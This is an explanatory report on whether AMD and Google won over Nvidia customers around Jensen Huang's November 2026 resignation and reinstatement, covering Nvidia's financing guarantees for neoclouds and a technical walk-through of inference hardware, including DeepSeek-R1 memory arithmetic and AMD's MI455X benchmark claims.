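# AMD's and Google's Reported Gains Among Nvidia Customers After Jensen Huang's Exit

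## What was reported about AMD and Google, and what had happened at Nvidia?

Nvidia, an American company, supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). In mid-November 2026, The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that AMD and Google were winning over some of Nvidia's customers. AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) sells chips of broadly the same type as Nvidia's. Google designs AI chips for its own data centers and has been offering them to more outside companies. The article came out days after Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had run it for 33 years, resigned as chief executive, but he was back in the job by November 23.

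### The article and its first example

The Information is a subscription technology news site, and non-subscribers can read only the headline and opening of the article. The free part is undated, but it places Huang's November 12 resignation "last week". The article was online by November 17, so it must have appeared between November 15 and November 17.

The Information wrote that AI chips from smaller rivals such as AMD "were starting to win converts" even before Huang resigned, and that his departure "is likely to reinforce that shift in sentiment". Its first example is Cirrascale, a 16-year-old cloud provider with 25 data centers. The free text ends at the word "started", so it doesn't include what Cirrascale started doing.

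The rest of the article concerns customers' unease about Nvidia's strategy, demand for AMD chips to run finished AI models, and Google's expanding market for its own chips. Any names, figures or quotations supporting those claims are available only to subscribers. The public page's topic tags, which include inference, TPU, OpenAI and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, are consistent with the claims but add no detail, so each claim needs support from other sources.

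In the two sentences that are free to read, The Information dated the shift to before the resignation, so by its own account the resignation did not start it. Its forecast of what the exit might add is about sentiment, which may not affect orders, since a buyer can feel worse about Nvidia and still have no better chip to buy. The headline's phrase "shakes customers" is much stronger than the sentences under it.

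Cirrascale had also turned to AMD before Huang resigned in November 2026. It calls itself a neocloud, meaning a smaller cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. By July 2025, it had announced that it would offer AMD's MI350 chips. By October 2025, its catalogue page, *AMD Instinct Series Cloud*, listed an older AMD chip, the MI300X, with the MI350 still to come. In the summer of 2026, Cirrascale announced that it would add Helios, AMD's new cabinet of tightly linked chips, once AMD made it generally available.

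Cirrascale presented Helios as another way to give customers "real choice in how they build". Alex Nataros, its chief technology officer for cloud services, said in a press release from Cirrascale (2026), reprinted by StorageNewsletter (2026) in August, that customers want to match the chip to the work and not be "locked into one path". These are sales documents, and a company launching an AMD product will naturally praise choice. Even so, they describe customers having more options rather than leaving Nvidia.

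### What the chips do, and who buys them

AI models like those behind chatbots consist mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by large tables of these parameters, layer after layer. An AI chip, or accelerator, does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor can do only a few. The accelerator also keeps the parameters beside the processor in fast stacked memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM), so that the multiplying circuits don't sit idle waiting for them.

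Training is the computation that produces the model. The chips run text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust its parameters to reduce that error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Training a large model takes thousands of synchronized chips running for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model. The chips compute a reply to each request, and the parameters no longer change. Language models read and write in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. They usually write a reply one token at a time, with a new pass through the parameters for each.

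Some arithmetic shows why inference is worth fighting over. A common rule of thumb puts inference at two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter per token, and training at about six. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 6 × 10²⁴ in all, and the developer pays for that once.
- Inference takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, for as long as people use the model.

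Once a model has processed 30 trillion tokens in use, three times the amount in its training text, inference has taken as many operations as training did. Operations are only a rough guide to cost, since memory often limits inference more than arithmetic does. But a rival can take substantial business from Nvidia without matching it at training.

Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), processors first designed for drawing images. Nvidia also sells them in rack-scale systems such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, in which a whole cabinet works as one machine. Developers program the GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

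AMD also sells GPUs, under the name Instinct, and has its own software platform, ROCm. *AMD targets cloud training and inference* (Peddie, 2026) distinguishes three processors in the current MI400 family: the MI450X and MI455X, which give Helios buyers a choice of memory, and the MI430X, which combines scientific computing with AI. AMD offers the family for both training and inference, so its interest in inference reflects where it finds buyers rather than a limit of the chips.

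Google designed its chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), for AI calculations from the start. Other companies can rent TPUs from Google Cloud. A newer arrangement would let customers install them in their own buildings. Advisor Perspectives (2025), citing an earlier report by The Information, described talks in which Meta might rent TPUs in 2026 and install them in its own data centers by 2027.

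The biggest buyers of AI chips are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They use some of the chips themselves and rent out the rest. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic need chips to train and run models, and get much of their supply through cloud companies. Neoclouds buy chips to rent them out. Ordinary enterprises, such as banks and hospital groups, mostly rent chips or buy a few servers. These categories overlap, and Google buys Nvidia's chips, rents them out and also competes with Nvidia.

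Sales are very uneven across these groups. In September 2026, The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* described Nvidia as increasingly reliant on a handful of buyers, some of which might cut back over time. The article considered this a good reason for Huang to invest in neoclouds and AI firms, which could grow into new customers. This concentration also means that one hyperscaler's decision can matter more to Nvidia than those of a great many companies the size of Cirrascale.

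### What counts as winning a customer

"Converts" is a loose word, and at least three different events could earn it.

A buyer may replace Nvidia with a rival, moving work from Nvidia's chips to AMD's or Google's and buying fewer chips from Nvidia, or none. This outcome would hurt Nvidia most. It would also be the most expensive for the buyer, who has to move software as well as hardware.

A buyer may instead keep buying from Nvidia but give part of its new spending to a second supplier. While total demand is growing quickly, Nvidia can lose share this way and still sell more chips every quarter.

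The buyer may instead run only a trial, renting or borrowing a modest number of chips to test their speed and cost on its own work. Trials are cheap and don't commit the buyer to a larger purchase. They can also be useful to a customer that doesn't intend to leave Nvidia, since a credible alternative helps in price negotiations.

OpenAI's agreement with AMD is a clear case of an Nvidia customer adding a second supplier. While Huang still ran Nvidia, The Information reported that AMD would sell OpenAI its newest AI chip and also give it warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for up to 10% of AMD. The Information wrote that Nvidia now had to share OpenAI's business. Huang said he was surprised that AMD would "give away 10% of the company" before it had built the product. He was criticizing a competitor, but the warrants do make the deal weaker evidence that OpenAI preferred AMD's chip,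 because AMD paid for the customer partly in its own stock.

OpenAI then looked at Google too. By October 28, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* had reported the plan, citing one unnamed person. The Information could not learn the price or other terms. A completed purchase would be a considerable success for Google because Nvidia is one of OpenAI's backers. The plan was public two weeks before Huang resigned, so his exit cannot explain it.

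Meta's case is older still and shows how slowly such changes happen. Fortune's *Nvidia* (2025) reported that in November 2025, Nvidia defended itself on X after news that Meta was considering moving part of its AI infrastructure to TPUs. Nvidia claimed to be "a generation ahead" of Google's chips. Advisor Perspectives valued the possible sale at billions of dollars and compared it with Google's agreement to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs. Both reports concerned talks about only part of Meta's computing. On October 26, 2026, Nvidia announced an expanded collaboration with Meta on Meta's Muse models, which Meta would have had little reason to agree to if it were leaving Nvidia.

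Microsoft is AMD's notable gain among hyperscalers. In July, Morgan (2026) reported in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* that Microsoft had chosen AMD's GPUs and CPUs (the general-purpose processors that run alongside the GPUs) for large AI clusters. This goes well beyond a trial, but it doesn't mean Microsoft is replacing Nvidia, because a company that large can fill whole clusters with AMD chips and keep buying Nvidia's for others.

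Many other possible buyers of the MI400 family have yet to test it. Writing on November 16, Peddie thought AMD's inference throughput (how much output its chips can produce in a given time) could make it competitive, but said buyers still needed prices, energy data and benchmarks on their own applications to calculate the systems' running costs. The Hindustan Times also expected that the rivals' gains might come slowly.

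In the best-documented wins for AMD and Google before the resignation, customers added the two companies' chips alongside Nvidia's, or planned to. Nothing in the free part of The Information's article contradicts this, but many readers would infer larger gains from the headline.

### Huang's resignation and return

The scandal that led to the resignation lasted about two weeks. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) traced it to reports, attributed to The New York Times, that US intelligence believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a woman Huang had a relationship with to spy on him. The newspaper later reported a second relationship, with one of his direct reports. In a memo to Nvidia staff, *A Message to Our Company*, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife.

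The company's own statements, with a few press reports, give the sequence:

- November 8: the board opened an investigation under a committee of independent directors. Nvidia stated that the board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, and that it had confidence in Huang.
- November 10: the independent directors announced, through Nvidia, that they had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to carry out the investigation.
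- November 12: Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and kept her finance post. Harvey C. Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. The board began a search for a permanent successor, inside and outside the company.
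- November 17: Jones told analysts on the quarterly earnings call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, as Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, recounted.
- November 22: President Donald Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.
- November 23: the board voted unanimously to do so. Kress went back to being chief financial officer only, and Jones remained chair, as Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reported.

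Nvidia's November 12 announcement thanked Huang but gave no reason for his resignation and did not mention the allegations. Jones said through Nvidia that he expected "customer commitments and product roadmap to continue without interruption", which was useful to customers with chips on order. The change of chief executive did not alter any chip's price or performance.

Smaller companies that relied on Nvidia's support had more to worry about. By November 14, Palazzolo was asking in *Jensen Huang Is Out; Are Inference Providers Screwed?* whether Huang's exit would hurt inference providers, which charge other businesses to run AI models for them. Nolan found that some investors similarly feared that Nvidia's investments and its support for the wider industry could weaken or collapse without Huang.

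The Information published its article during the eleven days Huang was out of the job, when Nvidia had an interim chief executive and was looking for a permanent one. It forecast that his departure would reinforce the shift toward AMD and Google. A customer who had begun reconsidering Nvidia because he was gone had little time to act before he came back.

Some uncertainty remained after his return. Nvidia said the directors would finish their investigation and the company would keep cooperating with government inquiries. The board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company is looking for its first chief compliance officer. Nolan, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has opened a civil probe into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

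## What worries Nvidia's customers about its strategy?

Very little of the evidence that customers worry about Nvidia's strategy comes from named customers. Most of it comes from anonymous sources in news reports, Nvidia's filings, and analysts and investors reasoning about what a buyer should fear. Customers have good reason to keep quiet, since many need Nvidia's chips and some need its funding, but their silence alone doesn't show that they are unhappy. The best-documented concern is about that funding.

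### Nvidia helps its customers pay for its chips

A neocloud that wants a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia servers usually has to borrow most of the price. Lenders typically advance 70% to 80% of the equipment's value, according to Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. But lenders generally also want a hyperscaler, or a company with similarly strong credit, to promise to pay for the capacity for about five years whether it uses it or not. Many neoclouds can't get that promise. Nvidia offers a substitute, which can have several parts:

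- Nvidia buys shares in the neocloud. The cash goes toward the part of the cost that lenders won't cover.
- Nvidia guarantees the lease on the data center, and pays the landlord if the neocloud defaults.
- Nvidia promises to rent the computing capacity itself, at prices fixed in advance and typically for six years, if the neocloud can't find customers who will pay more. This promise is known as a backstop.

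The lender can now rely on Nvidia's credit rating instead of the neocloud's. The neocloud gets its loan, buys the chips from Nvidia and looks for customers. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, it rents out each GPU for $6.75 an hour in the first year, when Nvidia's promised price is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23 an hour, and the neocloud keeps the remaining $5.52. Nvidia has already made a separate profit from selling the chips.

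If demand falls and market rents drop below the promised price, the neocloud hands its capacity to Nvidia, which has to pay for it. To prepare for this, lenders size their loans so that the neocloud's cash flow at Nvidia's promised price is at least 1.3 times its debt payments. The lender therefore gets its money back, while the neocloud's owners earn nothing or lose a little. Nvidia is left paying for computing that few others want, probably just as its chip sales are falling and its shares in the neocloud are losing value. Nishball and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells advice to these lenders. They are optimistic about the arrangement, but in their own example Nvidia still takes on much of the risk of a slump.

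On November 17, 2026, Nvidia disclosed guarantees of up to $118 billion, $9.5 billion more than a quarter earlier. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026), citing the company's financial commentary, explained that Nvidia pays only if partners default and the agreements' other conditions are met. Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

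Up to $105 billion of the total is for one project, the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, where OpenAI has agreed to 20-year leases. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, gave the terms in August, as quoted by the market-research firm Jon Peddie Research. The guarantee supports land, power and buildings for about 4.25 gigawatts of data centers. It takes effect in phases as the data centers become ready, with the first phase due in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. In November, Kress added that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia therefore owes nothing if the project stalls before then.

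So almost nine-tenths of the headline figure could not come due for at least a year. The rest, which covers guarantees outside the OpenAI deal, has grown quickly, from $3.5 billion in the July quarter to about $13 billion (the new total minus OpenAI's $105 billion).

Nvidia has made other commitments besides these guarantees. In October, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* called the company "something of a central bank" for businesses that expand its market beyond the tech giants. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarized the tally behind that headline as as much as $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments as of July, plus more than $7 billion invested directly in AI cloud providers. Guarantees made up $108.5 billion of the commitments, and the other $56 billion appears to be capacity backstops and leases.

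Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia's support comes back to it as chip sales. Kress answered them on the August earnings call, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026). She said that independent lenders judge every deal on its merits, that Nvidia was "not making loans", and that a shortage of computing, not of customers, was holding back the AI labs it supports. She also argued that Nvidia could move chips from a failed customer to another, and that its commitments would not all come due at once. Her point about moving chips is persuasive if one neocloud fails, but much weaker if many fail together, because the same slump would leave few other customers to take the chips.

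Investors and neoclouds have opposite fears about Nvidia's strategy. Investors fear that Nvidia is promising too much. When reports appeared in July that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI, the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default roughly doubled, from 0.40% to 0.82%, according to a fund manager quoted by Gerut.

Neoclouds and startups fear that Nvidia will stop financing them. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that startups expected a large pullback under Kress, who had been wary of some of Huang's deals. But the Journal found that the pullback began under Huang. He and Kress started questioning the returns about a month after Nvidia announced the financing program in July, and by the end of August Nvidia had paused some deals. In November, Kress told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at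 which companies to help. She described the financing terms she had set out as a clarification, not a change of policy.

Nvidia's money can also limit a customer's choice of chips. In return for the guarantee, the Ohio campus must use only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. OpenAI can still use AMD's or Google's chips elsewhere, but the campus is one of its largest sites.

### Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips

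Huang said in August that demand was growing faster than Nvidia's suppliers could support. When a product is scarce, the seller can choose who waits and charge more. The fund manager whom Gerut quoted estimated that Nvidia had been raising prices by about 15% to pass on the cost of memory, and thought this was risky while customers still didn't know what return they would earn on AI. The trade site SiliconANGLE advised business buyers in August to seek multi-year allocations.

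Even the largest customers seem careful not to upset Nvidia. In 2025, The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Amazon and Google each told Huang about new versions of their own AI chips before announcing them. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang*, the sources said that Nvidia's chips are so important to both companies' clouds that neither wants to surprise Huang, who controls the supply. Tom's Hardware went further and wrote that customers were trying not to get cut off.

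That last step is an inference. The article gives no example of Nvidia withholding chips to punish a customer, and companies that do billions of dollars of business together often warn each other of awkward news. The practice doesn't seem to have held Google back, since it has gone on to offer its TPUs to more of Nvidia's customers. The report is better evidence of caution among Nvidia's customers than of any threat from Nvidia.

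Huang was blunter with some smaller customers. In October 2026, he met the chief executives of several neoclouds at Nvidia's conference in Berlin and told them to get their customers to pay up front. According to two executives who heard him and one who heard about it from others, he said they weren't charging enough, that "I don't even need you guys", and that he could give all the capacity to Elon Musk. Dina took the account from the Journal. Huang may have been exaggerating, but any of them whose business depended on Nvidia's next shipment had reason to think about a second supplier.

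According to the same report, Huang had told his finance team that big cloud providers planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia committed to buying more chip wafers and memory than it needed. This seems to conflict with his public statements about scarcity, but both could be true if demand was strong overall and a few very large buyers had trimmed their plans. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers have kept rising, from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). With commitments that large, Nvidia needs its customers to keep buying, which gives the largest of them considerable bargaining power.

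### Nvidia backs its customers' competitors

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all buy Nvidia's chips while designing their own. Parekh sees the neoclouds as Huang's response, since they give Nvidia alternative customers that run on its chips and are partly funded by it. For Microsoft or Amazon, this means a major supplier is helping to fund competing clouds that rent out the same chips.

The strategy has produced a large group of customers other than hyperscalers, which provided $47.5 billion, or 44%, of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October quarter. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated that Nvidia took an average of 60 days to collect its bills in the July quarter, up from 45, and inferred that it had extended payment terms to help fund these buyers.

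Nvidia may also back the rivals of its smaller customers. By October it held $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang*. The Journal counted 129 venture deals that Nvidia joined in the past year, up from 49 in 2023. A startup that buys Nvidia's chips may therefore compete with one that Nvidia partly owns, and a neocloud without a backstop has to compete for loans with neoclouds that have one.

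Nvidia also rents computing from its customers. In an early $1.3 billion deal, it rented its own chips back from CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud. In September 2025 it agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of any capacity CoreWeave could not sell over the next seven years. Nvidia's research teams can use some of this computing. But if it ever had to take over a lot of capacity under its backstops, it might want to rent out the excess, and would then compete with the companies it had set out to help.

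Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face also sells a service for running those models, so the acquisition could bring Nvidia into more direct competition with inference providers, some of which are its customers.

Kress defends the investments by saying they create business for Nvidia and widen the range of companies building on its technology, at limited risk. That addresses shareholders' concerns more than those of a cloud provider whose rival has received Nvidia's money. Still, the conflict of interest is mostly analysts' inference from the deals. The evidence that it worries customers would be stronger if a large buyer cited it as a reason for choosing other chips.

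### Product plans, leadership and export limits

A company planning a data center that will open in 2028 has to design its power supply and cooling for machines that don't exist yet, so it depends on Nvidia keeping to its schedule. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, with Vera Rubin Ultra planned for 2027 and a platform called Feynman for 2028. If a product is late, the buyer could have an expensive building without suitable machines to put in it.

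Hyperscalers got Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest product, working in their data centers in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation, Grace Blackwell. Kress also said that supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. Both make the 2027 product look safer, but neither helps much in predicting whether engineers will finish a new design on time for 2028.

Huang's resignation raised the question of who would make such plans. On the November 17 call, Kress, then interim chief executive, promised that Nvidia's commitment to its customers would not change and said that customers, suppliers and partners were "100% behind us". She had every reason to say so, and her claim does not establish what the customers themselves thought. Asked about keeping staff, she acknowledged that employees had "diverse opinions" about what had happened.

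Kerravala thought the call settled whether Nvidia could operate without its founder in the short term but left open who would decide its direction. He gave more weight to the raised forecast than to the strong quarterly results, which he noted couldn't show how the company was doing without Huang because the quarter had ended before he left. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that Nvidia had also put off its full quarterly filing to "the coming weeks". Nvidia usually publishes the filing on the same day as its results, so lenders and neoclouds that wanted the complete terms of its commitments had to wait.

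The board reinstated Huang six days after the call, ending the immediate leadership gap. Even with him back, Nvidia may not be as generous with its money as before. He had begun the pullback himself, and Kress, who doubted some of the deals, is still finance chief.

Export limits are a less immediate worry for most customers. One Chinese account of the earnings call, 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), listed new US export rules and the company's leadership upheaval among the uncertainties facing Nvidia. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter already assumes no revenue from AI computing chips for data centers in China, so tighter limits on China alone would have little effect on it. They might even leave more chips for buyers elsewhere. Rules that reached more countries would be a bigger problem for neoclouds outside the United States, but those buyers could not avoid the rules by switching to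 AMD, because US export law also applies to its advanced chips.

### Why small cloud companies and inference providers have more at stake

Hyperscalers can pay for chips from their profits or borrow cheaply on their own credit, and they have their own chips as an alternative. If Nvidia stopped financing customers tomorrow, Microsoft and Amazon would lose nothing directly and might gain from weaker competition.

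Neoclouds' profits, by contrast, depend on the interest rate they pay. In July, CoreWeave's ordinary bonds yielded about 10%, while it could borrow at 5.9% for a project backed by Meta. In a model by Nishball and colleagues, raising a neocloud's borrowing cost from 5.6% to 10% cut its pretax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. By late October, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds had passed 15%, according to Parekh. At that rate, the same model would presumably show a loss. Investors had therefore turned against neoclouds weeks before Huang resigned, when Nvidia's support was already becoming harder to get.

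Firmus, an Australian neocloud, shows how heavily a customer can depend on Nvidia. Nvidia had taken part in its last three funding rounds, and in June agreed to backstop its purchase of an estimated $15 billion worth of server racks containing at least 170,000 Nvidia GPUs. In October, Firmus abandoned a stock market listing that would have valued it at about $30 billion, after global investors showed too little interest. The investment chief of a large Australian pension fund said he liked the company's story but not its price. Firmus then set out to raise at least $2 billion privately, and Nvidia was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

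Nscale, a British data-center company, received $700 million from Nvidia in 2025. It published plans for a listing in September 2026 but had not listed by late October. After Huang resigned, The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* described Nscale and Firmus as dependent on Nvidia's continued investment. Some neoclouds are less fragile, and Huang said in October that CoreWeave would not need another backstop from Nvidia.

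Inference providers have a related problem because they don't know how much computing they will need next year. Nishball and colleagues found that they would not sign contracts longer than a year, but neoclouds prefer five-year contracts because lenders do. The few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals in July sometimes demanded full payment in advance. Nvidia's backstop was meant partly to make short rentals possible, since a lender with Nvidia's promise doesn't need the neocloud to sign a long contract with somebody else. If Nvidia offers fewer backstops, short rentals are likely to become scarcer. If neoclouds follow Huang's advice from Berlin, their customers will also have to pay more of the price up front. This is the practical problem behind Palazzolo's question in November about what would happen to inference providers without Huang.

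The companies with the most to fear from a change at Nvidia are not always free to switch suppliers. A neocloud that replaced its planned Nvidia GPUs with AMD's would also need a new guarantor for its loan, whether AMD or someone else. An inference provider that only rents its chips has fewer ties to Nvidia and can try another supplier's chips when its contract ends, if a cloud company offers them and the provider's models run well on them.

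## Why do buyers choose AMD chips for inference?

A company that sells AI answers earns more on each one when the tokens are cheaper to produce. This makes inference the easiest place for AMD to compete, because buyers can run their own models on both companies' chips and compare the costs. AMD's newest chip has 50% more memory than Nvidia's and reads it slightly faster, which suits the slower stage of inference. It also produced more tokens than Nvidia's chip in AMD's own test. But AMD's largest customers signed up before the chip was on sale, and two of them received rights to AMD stock as part of the deal.

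Most of AMD's AI business was already in inference before the new chip arrived. The headline of Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs* reported that AMD's largest AI deployments were for inference. One reason is that inference is less risky to move to different chips than training. In a large training run, one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. An inference provider can send a tenth of its requests to AMD servers and move them back if the results disappoint.

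### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Both stages use the same parameters, or weights, but they strain different parts of the chip. During prefill, the processor reads a block of weights from HBM once and applies it to every token in the prompt, which may contain thousands. It does so much arithmetic for each byte it reads that its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs.

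During decode for a single user, the processor reads the same block but applies it to only one token, then has to read it again for the next. The multiplying circuits are idle nearly all the time, and the speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its HBM.

AMD's main new AI chip, the MI455X, can do arithmetic far faster than its memory can supply data when decoding for one user. According to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, it can perform up to 40.26 quadrillion four-bit operations a second and read 23.3 terabytes (TB) a second from memory, or about 1,700 operations for every byte read. Decoding for one user needs only four operations per byte, because each four-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token. The chip would therefore use less than a quarter of one percent of its arithmetic capacity.

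HBM also has to hold a cache for each conversation. The cache stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again for later ones. During decode, the chip reads the cache for every new token. Because the cache grows with the conversation, memory size limits how many users a chip can serve at once and how long their conversations can be.

### A worked example with DeepSeek-R1

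DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a common test for inference hardware. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, known as experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token. If each parameter takes up half a byte:

- The weights need 671 billion × 0.5 bytes, or about 336 gigabytes (GB). They fit in one MI455X, which has 432 GB, with 96 GB to spare. They don't fit in one MI450X, a cheaper version with 288 GB.
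- Each new token requires the chip to read 37 billion × 0.5 bytes, or 18.5 GB.
- At 23.3 TB a second, the chip can do that about 1,260 times a second, so one user can get at most 1,260 tokens a second from one chip.

Prefill is far quicker than decoding. A 30,000-token prompt takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which the MI455X could finish in 55 milliseconds at its peak speed. Generating an answer of the same length would take 24 seconds at the decode limit.

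This calculation leaves out several things that slow the chip down. DeepSeek-R1 has an unusually compact cache, at about 70 kilobytes per token, but for a user with 100,000 tokens of context, the chip still has to read an extra 7 GB for every new token. This lowers the limit from 1,260 tokens a second to about 910. Chips also don't reach their peak bandwidth in practice, and each token passes through 61 layers in order, with a small delay at each. Developers tend to keep some parts of a model at higher precision, so the chip has more bytes to read.

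Other techniques can exceed the limit. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the predictions are right, one reading of the weights yields several tokens. An operator can also split the model across several chips, which read their shares of the weights at the same time.

### Why serving more users slows each one down

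Serving one user at a time would leave most of an MI455X unused. Providers therefore use batching, in which the chip reads the weights once to compute the next token for each of many users.

Suppose the chip serves 256 users, each with 5,000 tokens of context. Together, their tokens use nearly every expert, so at each step the chip has to read all 336 GB of weights, plus about 90 GB of caches, which takes 18 milliseconds. Each user gets about 55 tokens a second, compared with more than 1,200 for a user alone on the chip, but the chip's total output rises 11-fold to about 14,000 tokens a second. The weights and caches fill 426 of the chip's 432 GB, leaving little room for more users.

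Fifty-five tokens a second is still much faster than people read. Speed matters more for AI agents, which may write long chains of reasoning before they act. At that rate, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take six minutes, compared with 16 seconds when one user has the whole chip. Providers can therefore charge more for fast answers, but each chip produces fewer tokens overall when serving them.

Linking chips together eases the trade-off. If 72 chips share one copy of DeepSeek-R1, each holds less than 5 GB of the weights. With 256 users per chip, each chip reads about 95 GB at every step instead of 426 GB, which takes 4 milliseconds instead of 18. However, in nearly every layer, the chips have to send each token's intermediate results to the chips that hold the right experts and back. These links can become the new bottleneck, which is a large part of why AMD and Nvidia now design whole racks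 instead of only chips.

### The MI400 chips and the Helios rack

AMD launched the MI400 family on July 23, 2026, and added the MI450X on November 12. All three chips can read their memory at up to 23.3 TB a second. The table draws on Peddie's *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (2026).

| Chip | Memory | Main use | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI455X | 432 GB | Large AI models, long contexts | Helios racks shipping since early November |
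| MI450X | 288 GB | AI models that need less memory | Announced, with no price or availability date |
| MI430X | 432 GB | Scientific computing combined with AI | Expected in 2027 |

By AMD's figures, the MI455X has 2.9 times the memory bandwidth of AMD's previous chip, the MI355X, and more than four times the peak arithmetic speed at low precision. xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* put it at 4 to 34 times as fast as the MI355X on a newer DeepSeek model, with the largest gains where each user gets tokens quickly. Bandwidth and arithmetic speed alone can't account for a 34-fold gain. Linking more chips probably explains much of the rest, since splitting the model across them helps most when users want speed.

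A Helios rack holds 72 MI455X GPUs in 18 trays, each with four GPUs and one CPU. The GPUs have 31 TB of HBM in total. According to AMD's technical paper, each GPU can exchange data with the others in the rack at up to 3.6 TB a second. That is less than a sixth as fast as it reads its own memory, so there is an advantage to keeping the data a GPU needs in its own HBM. AlgeriaTech cited an estimate by the hardware site ServeTheHome that a full rack draws more than 245 kilowatts and each GPU more than two kilowatts.

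Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 also links 72 GPUs, each with 288 GB of memory. In *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, AMD claimed 50% more memory than Vera Rubin, but only 6% more memory bandwidth and up to 15% more peak four-bit arithmetic.

The MI455X's extra memory leaves room for more users. After storing one copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Helios rack with MI455X chips has about 30.8 TB left for caches, while a rack of 72 chips with 288 GB each has 20.4 TB. The Helios rack can therefore hold about 50% more conversations, or conversations about 50% longer. Peddie wrote that workloads above 288 GB need the MI455X, which is true for buyers who want the whole model on one chip, but few large providers work that way. Nvidia, for example, has run DeepSeek-R1 on Vera Rubin by splitting it across the rack.

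Large memory capacity is most useful to providers whose users upload long documents or run agents for hours. A provider whose customers send short questions may never fill the memory, and would be paying for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it doesn't need. AMD introduced the MI450X for such buyers.

### AMD's test and the outside benchmarks

AMD published its strongest evidence on November 12, the day Huang resigned. According to ServerNews' summary of the announcement, *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026), the MI455X in a Helios system produced 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, up to 30% more than Nvidia's latest published result for Vera Rubin. AMD had run the test in October, before the scandal broke, but 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 내홍 속 AMD 차세대 AI 칩 공세…"추론 성능 30% 앞서*, described the company as going on the offensive while Nvidia was in turmoil.

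The test followed the rules of MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Chipmakers and cloud companies submit results to MLCommons. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 1,183,327 tokens a second for a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack in version 6.1 of the benchmark, or 16,435 per GPU. AMD's figure is 29.8% higher.

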